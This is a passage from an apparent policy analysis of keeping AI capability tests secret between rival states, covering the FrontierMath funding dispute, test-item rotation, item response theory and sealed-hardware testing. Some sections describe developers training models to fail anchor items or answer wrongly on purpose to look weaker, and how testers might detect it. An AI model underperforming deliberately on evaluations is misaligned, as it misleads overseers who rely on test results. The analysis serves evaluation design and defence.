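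But poor hosting of open models would produce the same pattern, and so would leaks of private tests to the developers of closed models, who have had some access to two of the "private" tests, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. The private and public tests also measure different abilities. The pattern is therefore a reason to suspect contamination of public tests, but it can't show how much there was.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

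FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher in the field hours or days to solve. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed agreements to keep them confidential. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

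On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark that day, but did not say that the company had most of the problems and solutions. This became public the next month, after people online began asking about the arrangement.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians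 that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them never heard this. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with them.

Two safeguards were supposed to protect the test: a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published its account, so the set could not have confirmed o3's score at the time of the announcement.

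One of the mathematicians asked how anyone could verify that OpenAI had kept the agreement. Other critics wanted the agreement in writing, because a company that breaks a written promise risks more if a whistleblower comes forward. Several thought a ban on training was too narrow, because OpenAI could still use the problems to choose between experimental versions of its models. Some contributors had hoped to help the public track AI's progress and would not have wanted to help OpenAI speed it up.

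There was a reasonable case for believing OpenAI. Difficult tests that a model hasn't seen are valuable to its developer, and training on the problems would have ruined this one. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own tests.

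### What the held-back problems could detect

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders have no way to check. A jump in score from 2% to 25% could come from a much better model, from training on the problems, or from using them to choose between versions of the model.

Comparing scores on the held-back problems with scores on the rest could reveal a large effect, but 50 problems are too few to reveal a small one. If a model solved 25% of the held-back problems, it would have to solve about 44% of the other 250 for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A ten-point boost would probably go unnoticed. The comparison would also not reveal any improvement that carried over to both groups, which might happen if OpenAI had used the problems to choose a better training method.

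Withholding only the solutions also gives less protection as models improve. By June 2026, the best model on the leaderboard was solving 87% of the main set, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that has the questions could now get most of the answers by running a leading model on them.

OpenAI and Epoch AI had a contract, a working relationship and reputations to protect, but outsiders still had to take the promise on trust. Rival governments would have much weaker reasons to keep such a promise, and there would be no court that both would obey to enforce it.

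Before using test items bought from a contractor, a government should ask who owns them, who else has a copy, and whether any contract prevents the contractor from answering. Epoch AI could not have answered those questions publicly in November 2024 without OpenAI's permission.

### Errors in nearly half the problems

Keeping a test secret also means fewer people can find its mistakes. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, and Epoch AI lets outsiders read models' full attempts only for the ten public problems in the main set.

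In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and had people check them before it changed the scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five. In Tier 4, a later set of 50 especially hard problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, it found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Some of these errors had probably been there since the launch 19 months earlier.

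Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score went up, but the rankings stayed similar. This makes sense if the usual problem was a wrong answer key, which marks down any model that answers correctly.

Similar rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard, but a government testing for dangerous abilities cares more about the score itself. If correct answers to all 147 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, and a government that restricted models scoring above 60% would not have restricted it.

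Secrecy probably helped these errors go unnoticed, since mathematicians would have tried the problems if Epoch AI had published them. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors. MATH is public, and it still had the scoring fault that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Epoch AI eventually found the FrontierMath errors without publishing the problems, though it might have struggled to do so in 2024, when AI models could solve very few of them.

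Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the audit among Epoch's work for OpenAI, which also owns many of the problems and competes on the leaderboard. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the corrections. But a state testing a rival's model could hardly let the rival pay for repairs to the test, and would need someone else to look for errors.

A neutral referee could do this by checking a small random sample. With errors in 42% of the problems, a sample of 12 would contain about five faulty ones on average, and only about one such sample in 700 would contain none. But checking one problem could take an expert days, and the referee might still miss a subtle mistake.

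Puzzles are easier to check than questions about pathogens. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, which is good evidence that the tasks make sense but also means that people outside the organisation have seen them. A government could not show questions about pathogens to the public, and might have only a few cleared specialists who could check them.

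Using AI to review test questions requires fewer specialists, but a government that did this through a company's API would give the company both the questions and the answers. Running a model on the government's own machines would be safer, even if a closed model would find more of the mistakes.

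## Replacing test questions while keeping scores comparable

A private test set stops being private once testers send it through a rival's API. The usual remedy is rotation, retiring items after use and replacing them with new ones, so that a developer gains little by keeping copies. But if every item is new, testers can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference comes from the models or the items. If a model gets 60% in March and its successor gets 50% on new items in September, the successor may be weaker, or the September items may be harder.

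### How long a bank of questions lasts

A test score depends partly on which items the testers happened to pick. If a model gets about half of n items right, the standard error of its score is about 50/√n percentage points. That is 5 points for a test of 100 items and 2.5 points for a test of 400. A bank of 2,000 items, each used once, is enough for twenty tests of 100 or five tests of 400.

Comparing two tests takes more items because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points for two 100-item tests and 3.5 points for two 400-item tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers could detect a change of about 14 points with the smaller tests or 7 with the larger ones. A state that wants to notice gradual progress needs the larger tests, and its bank would supply only five of them.

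If the testers write all 2,000 items at the start and divide them at random, no form (version of the test) should be systematically harder than another. The error figures above already allow for chance differences in difficulty between forms. Scores become difficult to compare when the items run out and other people write the next batch, perhaps years later.

Putting the items back after each test would be cheaper. Suppose testers draw 100 items at random from the 2,000 each time. By the tenth test, the model's owner will have seen about 37% of the items on average. If it has trained the model to answer all of those correctly, a model that would otherwise score 50% will score about 68%.

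Rotation matters mainly for closed models, since testers can reuse items that they run only on downloaded weights.

### Kaplan and the GRE

The best-known failure from reusing questions involved the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools. In November 1993, Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computerised version that chose each question based on the student's earlier answers. Students could take it on almost any day, so ETS had to reuse questions. According to the federal judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), ETS used a single pool of questions until the beginning of October 1994 and then a second one.

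Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the test in the second half of 1994. It used what they remembered to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use, which it gave to ETS. Kaplan estimated that it had 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). The president of ETS told the newspaper, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions."

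ETS suspended the test for the last week of December, began rotating question pools in January, and offered fewer testing days until August. It also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Kaplan settled in 1998 for $150,000 and promised not to memorise questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

In *ETS and Test Cheating*, FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, quotes court documents in which ETS's own test developers warned, a year before the launch, that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. Yet in May 1994 ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it was using many pools at once. Motz called that assurance "ill-founded".

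Kaplan needed 22 people because each could remember only part of a test, whereas the owner of an AI model has its logs.

In a 1994 article archived by Elon University, a critic named Katzman suggested drawing test questions from a larger, published bank of 10,000, too many for students to memorise and share. A bank of that size would probably not stop an AI developer, given that Baidu's ERNIE model could recite most of GSM8K's roughly 1,300 problems.

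The GRE's questions leaked again a few years later. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reported in 2002 that ETS had found current and past questions on Chinese and Korean websites. ETS had compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Average verbal scores there had risen by as much as 100 points, according to the South China Morning Post. ETS went back to paper tests in those places and planned a new GRE that would use each question only once, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*. The Harvard Crimson reported that ETS dropped the plan after four years and $12 million because it couldn't provide enough seats and test centres.

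The $12 million was for the whole redesign, so it doesn't give a price per question. No public price seems to exist for an expert-written question on pathogens or industrial control systems. If an expert needs two days to write a question and a colleague needs one day to check it, 2,000 questions would take 6,000 working days, or about 27 years of one person's work, and most governments have few people who could do it.

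### Adjusting for difficulty

Item response theory is a statistical method for comparing test-takers who answered different questions. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Its chance is 73% if the item is one unit easier and 27% if it is one unit harder. CAISI uses this formula to combine results from different benchmarks.

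Suppose the March form has 50 items of difficulty −1 and 50 of difficulty 0, while the September form has 50 of difficulty 0 and 50 of difficulty 1. The table shows how many items a model with an ability of 0.5 should get right on each form.

| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Expected right in March | Expected right in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 81.8% | 40.9 of 50 | no such items |
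| 0 | 62.2% | 31.1 of 50 | 31.1 of 50 |
| 1 | 37.8% | no such items | 18.9 of 50 |
| Total | | 72 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

To estimate a model's ability, testers find the value of θ at which the expected total score equals the actual score. A model that scores 72 in March and 50 in September gets an estimate of 0.5 both times. The adjustment makes the two results comparable but no more precise, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2.

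In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried this on real results from 22 datasets. From each dataset they drew 50 easy sets and 50 hard sets of 100 questions each. A model's average score on one of these sets often differed greatly from its score on the full dataset, while the ability estimates agreed well with the full dataset. But the method relied on knowing the questions' difficulty from other models' answers, which testers don't have for new secret questions.

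The formula also assumes that the same items are hardest for every model, which isn't quite true. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term because models can differ systematically in which items favour them. Item difficulty may also depend on language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares item difficulties across translations of two benchmarks, and uses the items whose difficulty ranking varies least to put the languages on one scale. American testers who measured difficulty in English and then tested a Chinese model in Chinese would need a similar check.

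Once testers know how difficult their questions are, they can choose ones near the model's level, which give more information than questions it will almost certainly pass or fail. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, choosing questions this way reduced the number needed by 53% on average, so a question bank might last about twice as long. But it is a bad idea when testing through a rival's API, because the rival could infer from a harder question that its model had answered the previous one correctly.

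### Anchor items

To compare forms, testers need to measure the difficulty of all of them on one scale. The traditional method is to repeat some items, called anchor items, in successive forms. If a model does as well as before on the anchor items but worse on the new ones, the new ones are probably harder.

Anchors are the most exposed items in a test, because the model's owner sees them more than once and can identify them by looking for repeats. A leaked anchor also does more damage than another leaked item. Suppose a model got 60% of all items right in March. In September it is no more able and the new items are no harder, but its owner has trained it on the anchors, and it gets 80% of those right. Under the Rasch formula, that is a gain of about one unit, so the testers would conclude that the model had become one unit more able. Since it still gets 60% of the new items right, they would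 also conclude that the new items were one unit harder than the old ones. If they used those difficulties to judge another model, they would overestimate that model's ability too.

A state that wants a low score could train its model to fail the anchors instead. The testers would then think the new items were easier than they are, and underestimate every model they later tested with those items.

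*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats contamination as a failure of anchor items and looks for it by comparing a model's accuracy on original and reworded items. One deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on a GSM8K leaderboard when scored on reworded problems. Models that had trained on the reworded items escaped this check, but Xiao and Cheng caught them with newly generated items, on which they scored about 33 points lower.

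Rewording the test questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, all fairly old. Xiao and Cheng infer that contamination had mostly raised the models' scores by similar amounts, so each score could still be too high.

Testers can tolerate a few bad anchors. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) filters its anchors before linking two periods, and points out that the rest need to be stable only as a group. But if a developer trained its model on every anchor, the whole group would shift, and filters that look for outliers would probably miss it. Using each anchor only twice would limit exposure, but the developer would still have seen it before the second use.

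### Three sources of new items

Newly written questions are the hardest to train toward, because nobody outside the testing state has seen them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, scored 42%, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, the scores were closer, at 75% and 90%. The wider gap on PortBench would be expected if training had inflated GLM-5.2's public score, but GLM-5.2 could also be worse at rewriting software in another language, since the two tests measure different skills.

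A developer that learns what kind of task to expect, such as rewriting software in a new language, can practise for it even if the questions are new.

Testers can also take items from recent events or contests. Singh cites LiveBench, which regularly adds questions from recent material, and LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new programming problems. A model can't have trained on a contest held after its training ended, but later models can, and CAISI's results suggest how quickly such items may stop being useful. Its three mathematics sets come from contests dated 2024 and 2025, and all five models in its July 2026 table scored between 95% and 100% on them. These sets no longer show which model is better. Some of the models may have trained on the problems, or they may simply have become good enough to solve them.

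A rival state can read the problems from a public contest as soon as the testers can, so the testers would have to use them on a model that existed before the contest. The model's owner could provide a hash of the weights beforehand, but the testers would still need a way to confirm that the model they were testing used those weights.

Newly disclosed software flaws provide a steady supply of new questions for cyber tests. ExploitBench, another test in CAISI's assessment, uses 41 flaws found after 2023 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Tests about pathogens have no similar supply of new questions.

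The cheapest method is to generate items from templates, for instance by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. The evidence is mixed on whether this stops a model from benefiting from training on leaked items. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, memorised solutions no longer helped once the items were changed, but in *LeakScale*, learned facts still did. A developer that saw enough items could also work out the template, generate thousands more items and train on them.

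A model tends to get items from the same template right or wrong together, so these items provide less information than the same number of independent items. If 400 items come from 20 templates and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only as informative as 38 independent items, and its standard error is about 8 percentage points instead of 2.5.

Rewording old items can change their difficulty too. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the right ending for a passage. Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on reworded items because the rewording had made the endings harder to tell apart. A tester who didn't know this might have wrongly concluded that those models had been trained on the original test.

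Truong and colleagues trained a small Llama model to write new questions at a chosen difficulty. It wrote 64 candidates at a time, and a second program picked the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. For eight models that weren't used to set the difficulty scale, abilities measured on generated safety questions correlated at 0.81 with those measured on the original questions. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but eight models is a small sample, and even with a high correlation the ability estimates could all be too high or too low. Truong and colleagues say that experts still need to review the questions.

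It seems no one has published an experiment in which a developer deliberately trained toward all three kinds of test and compared the results. On the evidence so far, new expert-written items look safest, and a testing state would do well to save them for its most important tests.

### Measuring difficulty in private

Testers need to know how hard new questions are before they use them. Exam boards find out by adding unscored questions to real exams. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that this can take several months and several thousand test-takers, and that it exposes the questions. The equivalent for AI would be to try the questions on several companies' models through their APIs, which would give each company a copy of them.

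A testing state could try out new questions on downloaded models, using its own isolated machines. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links different sets of questions through a group of models that answered them all, so the sets don't need shared questions, known as anchor items. Testers could extend this method to secret tests by keeping a fixed group of downloaded models and giving each new version of the test to the whole group before using it. If the group averages 60% on one version and 50% on the next, the second is harder for those models, because the models haven't changed. This works better with AI than with students, who learn between exams.

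The group of reference models would have to be fairly large. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) added new datasets to an existing scale and predicted models' full scores to within two or three points from 100 questions per dataset, but they needed at least dozens of reference models. On one collection of tests, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only with about 100. Enough models are available to download, but many are variants of one another, so 100 of them may give much less information than 100 unrelated models would.

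The bigger problem is that the group may be too weak. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a scale built on a group of reference models places a new model poorly if the new model's ability lies outside the group's range. If every downloaded model fails an item, the testers know that the item is hard but not how hard. Such items may matter most when testing the strongest closed models. A government could try them on its own country's closed models, at some risk of a leak.

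Testers might also predict difficulty from a question's wording. Truong and colleagues did this with an open-weight Llama model, which a government could run itself, and the predictions worked about as well as difficulties measured from models' answers. However, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their text have had limited success. Truong and colleagues could draw on over 200,000 existing questions, while a government might have only a few hundred on pathogens. Predictions would probably be most useful as a first guess, which the testers could correct with the downloaded models' answers.

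Knowing how difficult the items are can also help testers notice deliberate wrong answers. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 2 should get about 95% of the easier items and 73% of the harder ones. If its developer trains it to give wrong answers half the time, it gets about 48% and 37%. A weaker model that wasn't trained to fail would get about 65% and 20% for the same total score, so with 50 items of each kind the difference should be easy to see. A careful developer could avoid this pattern by training its model to fail mostly the harder items, as a weaker model would.

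## Running tests inside sealed hardware

Rotating test items limits the harm after testers have exposed them through a rival's API. An enclave could prevent that exposure, because the model's owner shouldn't be able to read what the testers load into it. Two small pilots suggest that this can work between organisations on good terms. Rival states would also have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

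### How a model and a test can meet

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read anything in its memory. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave prevents this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Anyone who copied the memory would get scrambled data, and the temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

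Encryption alone doesn't protect either party, because the software inside the enclave can read everything and might send it out. Each party needs to know what software is running before it uploads anything. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program, and signs the hashes to produce a statement called an attestation.

A hash shows that the software matches a particular version, but not what that version does. The developers of the enclave software therefore publish its source code and make sure it always compiles to an identical file, which is known as a reproducible build. Anyone can compile the code, hash the result and compare it with the attestation, so neither party has to rely on the other's claims about the software. A single outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

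With the software that Trask and colleagues used, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The parties agree on the model and the kind of test.
2. One of them starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but it has no other special powers.
3. Each party sends the enclave a new random number and receives an attestation that includes it, which proves that the attestation isn't an old one. Each then checks the hashes.
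4. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both upload their code and secret files over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed.
8. They shut the enclave down, which destroys the memory key.

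The review is awkward if the code is secret, because the owner's code may reveal how the model is built and the tester's may reveal the scoring method. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

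The owner approves the test without reading the items, which creates a risk for the tested state. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of a tester who checks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's military. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an owner can limit what a test extracts by allowing only a small output, such as "pass" or "fail". That would stop a tester from copying the model, but the result could still reveal whether the model recognises the camouflage. Harack and colleagues suggest randomly replacing some of the secret items with openly developed ones of the declared kind. If the results change sharply, the secret items may not be what the tester said they were.

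### The two pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. Beers and Toner (2025) describe the set-up in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Anthropic supplied the model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. UK AISI supplied the test code and questions from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the trial used a five-row sample of it. Once both parties had loaded their files, the test took less than two hours, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both had approved.

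The trial was a rehearsal, since the model and the questions were both public. It showed that a government body and a company could agree on shared control of a test, but it provided little evidence of how well the enclave would resist theft. Anthropic could also read the test code, so a real test run this way would have protected the questions but not all of the method.

The second pilot, which Trask and colleagues describe in *Double Blind Evals*, used model weights and test items that were actually secret. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it doesn't publish, and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip in its own cloud. The test items were unused AILuminate prompts and, in a separate test, the private set from Singapore's AI safety institute.

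In the AILuminate test, staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, decrypted the model's replies and judged them. An enclave can therefore support tests that need human judgement, if the owner lets the tester see the replies rather than only a total. The replies reveal more about the model, so a state might refuse to show them to a rival.

Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia for a loss of speed of under 5%, and say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. They report neither scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot shows that the arrangement ran but not whether it gave the same results as an ordinary test.

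They also acknowledge several weaknesses:

- Gemini's software contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or hold it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. In principle, the uninspected code could have copied the prompts.
- The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact file, because Google's private signing keys go into each build.
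- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and the cloud, so the testers had to trust the company from which the enclave was supposed to protect them.
- Leading models are too big for one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, with encrypted connections between them.

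About half of the paper's authors work at Google, though they are open about the company's role. The size limit may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises its newer Blackwell chips as able to protect large clusters at near-normal speed, but the pilot didn't test this.

### Whether Beijing could trust American chips

Trask and colleagues say an enclave's guarantees hold as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against one of the parties, so the parties still have to trust those two companies. That assumption is reasonable when one company tests another's model, since a manufacturer caught helping to steal data would lose customers. It is much weaker between rival states, because a government could override both companies' promises, just as it could override a promise of zero data retention.

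The manufacturer could break the scheme without touching the machine, by misusing its certification keys to make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine enclave. Both parties would then see a valid attestation and send their secrets to a machine whose operator could read them.

The lowest layers of the enclave's software are also closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use them to target a particular one. This argument is more reassuring about a dishonest operator than about a government that can give orders to the manufacturer.

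Google, Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. The summons may have been partly a bargaining move in the trade dispute. But a government that publicly doubts American chips in its own data centres would find it hard to accept one as a neutral way to protect its secrets.

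China would be exposed in either role, because an American chip would hold its model weights if the US tested a Chinese model and its test items if China tested an American one.

Chinese engineers couldn't tell whether the chip was compromised by examining it. Harack and colleagues say nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that any technique that could would destroy it. China could buy 40 chips, take apart 39 chosen at random and use the remaining one. If someone had tampered with one of the 40, there would be only a 2.5% chance that it was the one in use. But this wouldn't reveal a weakness built into every chip unless the engineers could compare what they found with the confidential design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

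If the test ran on a Chinese chip, the United States would have to trust its rival's hardware. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced similar protections, according to Baker and colleagues, but American officials would hardly trust it with a classified test.

Running the same test on one chip from each country would make the result more credible, because a false score would go unnoticed only if both chips produced it. It would also make a leak more likely, because either chip could leak the secrets. Harack and colleagues give an example of two independent safeguards with 20% and 5% chances of failure. If those were the chances that each chip was compromised, there would be a 1% chance that both were, but a 24% chance that at least one was.

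### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Even if the manufacturer is honest, the machine's host could steal from it. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could eavesdrop by placing a cheap device between the processor and its memory. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats and work out the data behind them. The researchers recovered secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could pass off an unprotected machine, including an attached Nvidia chip, as a sealed one.

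Manufacturers generally say their enclaves are not designed to resist this kind of attack. Enclaves are still useful in a well-guarded commercial data centre, where few people can open a server. But a state that hosts a test on its own territory can give its engineers all the time and equipment they need.

Harack and colleagues argue that unrestricted physical access by a capable state undermines every form of hardware control. They cite evidence that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from inside an enclave, so the state may not need to open the machine. Ordinary flaws are also common, and Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but flaws in the hardware itself usually remain until someone replaces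 the chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls secure outside testing "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Scher and Thiergart wrote that if current chips have unfixable flaws, a solution could take several years. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats the warning about well-resourced state attackers.

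The Google pilot supports the optimistic half of that judgement, since it ran a private test on a private model inside an enclave. It does not address the warning, because the parties trusted each other and Google guarded the building. Even perfect hardware would not show whether the sealed model is the one that the tested state actually uses.

### Cryptography without a trusted chip

Two cryptographic methods would avoid relying on a chip manufacturer.

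A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A model's owner could commit to one set of weights, run the test and prove that those weights produced the answers. The tester would learn nothing else about the weights. But the owner has to run the model itself, so it has to see the test items. The method protects the owner's secrets and prevents some kinds of cheating, but it doesn't hide the test from the owner.

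Harack and colleagues say that current zero-knowledge methods require enormous amounts of computing and remain impractical at scale. They also doubt that such proofs can answer every question governments might ask about an AI system.

Secure multi-party computation hides both sides' material. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. In one version of the method, each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares. A 7 might become 12 and −5, with each party holding one. Neither share reveals the 7, but the parties can calculate with their shares and combine only their shares of the final result.

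To add two secret numbers, each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying them takes more work and usually requires the parties to exchange messages. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, so the method is far too slow for a long test of a leading model. It may suit a small final step, such as comparing a secret score with a secret pass mark so that the parties learn only whether the model passed.

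### Purpose-built chips and a shared building

Another option is to leave the AI chip as it is and add a simpler chip to guard it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof case. All data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it and ensure that only the agreed test result left the case. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

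The guarantee processor's design would be public, so both states could study it. It also wouldn't need the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could produce simple verification hardware together in older factories, which would reduce the need to trust Nvidia or Huawei.

No finished product exists yet. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and probably to need occasional physical inspections.

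The device could also add to Chinese suspicions. Petrie and colleagues describe how it could check a chip's location, or stop the chip from working unless an authority renewed its licence, which they say would amount to a remote off-switch. These functions are close to the ones that worried the Chinese regulator. Two rivals would probably have to start with a device that only does verification and has no forced updates.

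A jointly checked data centre would deal with physical access more directly. Harack and colleagues imagine a building in a neutral country that both states inspect and monitor with cameras and other sensors. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each state might also keep the right to erase or destroy the machines in an emergency, and both would want to be able to erase everything quickly because the host country could still seize the building by force.

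The building would also make a backdoor in a chip less useful. A compromised chip could still read the weights and the test items, but it would need a way to send them out. If the building had no outside connections and the two states destroyed the chips after the test, the thief would have to rely on a hidden radio signal, sound or a member of staff. Harack and colleagues warn that blocking all such routes is much harder than unplugging a cable. The lack of connections would also make the building harder for the two states to monitor remotely.

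People could also work inside the sealed environment. Harack and colleagues describe assessors who examine sensitive material and send out only a single yes-or-no judgement, which would help with answers that a program can't score. But assessors would remember the material afterwards. The strictest precaution Harack and colleagues consider is isolating assessors for years, but they think this would be unworkable in most cases. Microsoft and Huawei have set milder precedents by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

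The table compares the options for a leading closed model.

| Method | What it hides | Main costs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclave | Weights and items | Code review and trust in the chip's manufacturer | Two small pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, but not items | Enormous amounts of computing | Impractical at this scale |
| Secure multi-party computation | Weights and items | Heavy computing and constant messages | Too slow for a full test |
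| Purpose-built guard chip | Weights and items | New hardware and a supply chain that both sides monitor | Proposal |
| Jointly checked data centre | Weights and items, if its security holds | A building, guards and permanent monitoring | Proposal with unsolved security problems |

None of the sources gives a price for the last two. Harack and colleagues say that construction of a joint data centre could plausibly start immediately, but that the centre's main security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

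The most plausible arrangement for rivals is probably a commercial enclave inside a building that both states inspect. The enclave would protect the secrets from staff and software mistakes, and the building would protect the enclave from physical attack, so a thief would have to defeat both. The two states could start with one guarded room and a few machines for a handful of tests a year.

### Why long tests are harder to seal

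Both pilots used questions or prompts that the model could answer in text. A serious cyber test might instead give the model a simulated network, a set of hacking tools and several hours to break in. The simulated network would also have to run inside the enclave, along with its operating systems, which would have both known and unknown flaws. The model's owner would want to check that none of this software could copy the weights, but there might be millions of lines of code.

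The approved list of functions wouldn't help much. It works for code that only does arithmetic, but a cyber test has to let the model run commands nobody chose in advance.

Scher and Thiergart add that good tests may require testers to retrain the model or examine its internals. An enclave might allow this, but the parties would have to specify which code they approve and what the testers may learn. That gets complicated when testers choose each step based on the last result. For such tests, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre may be better.

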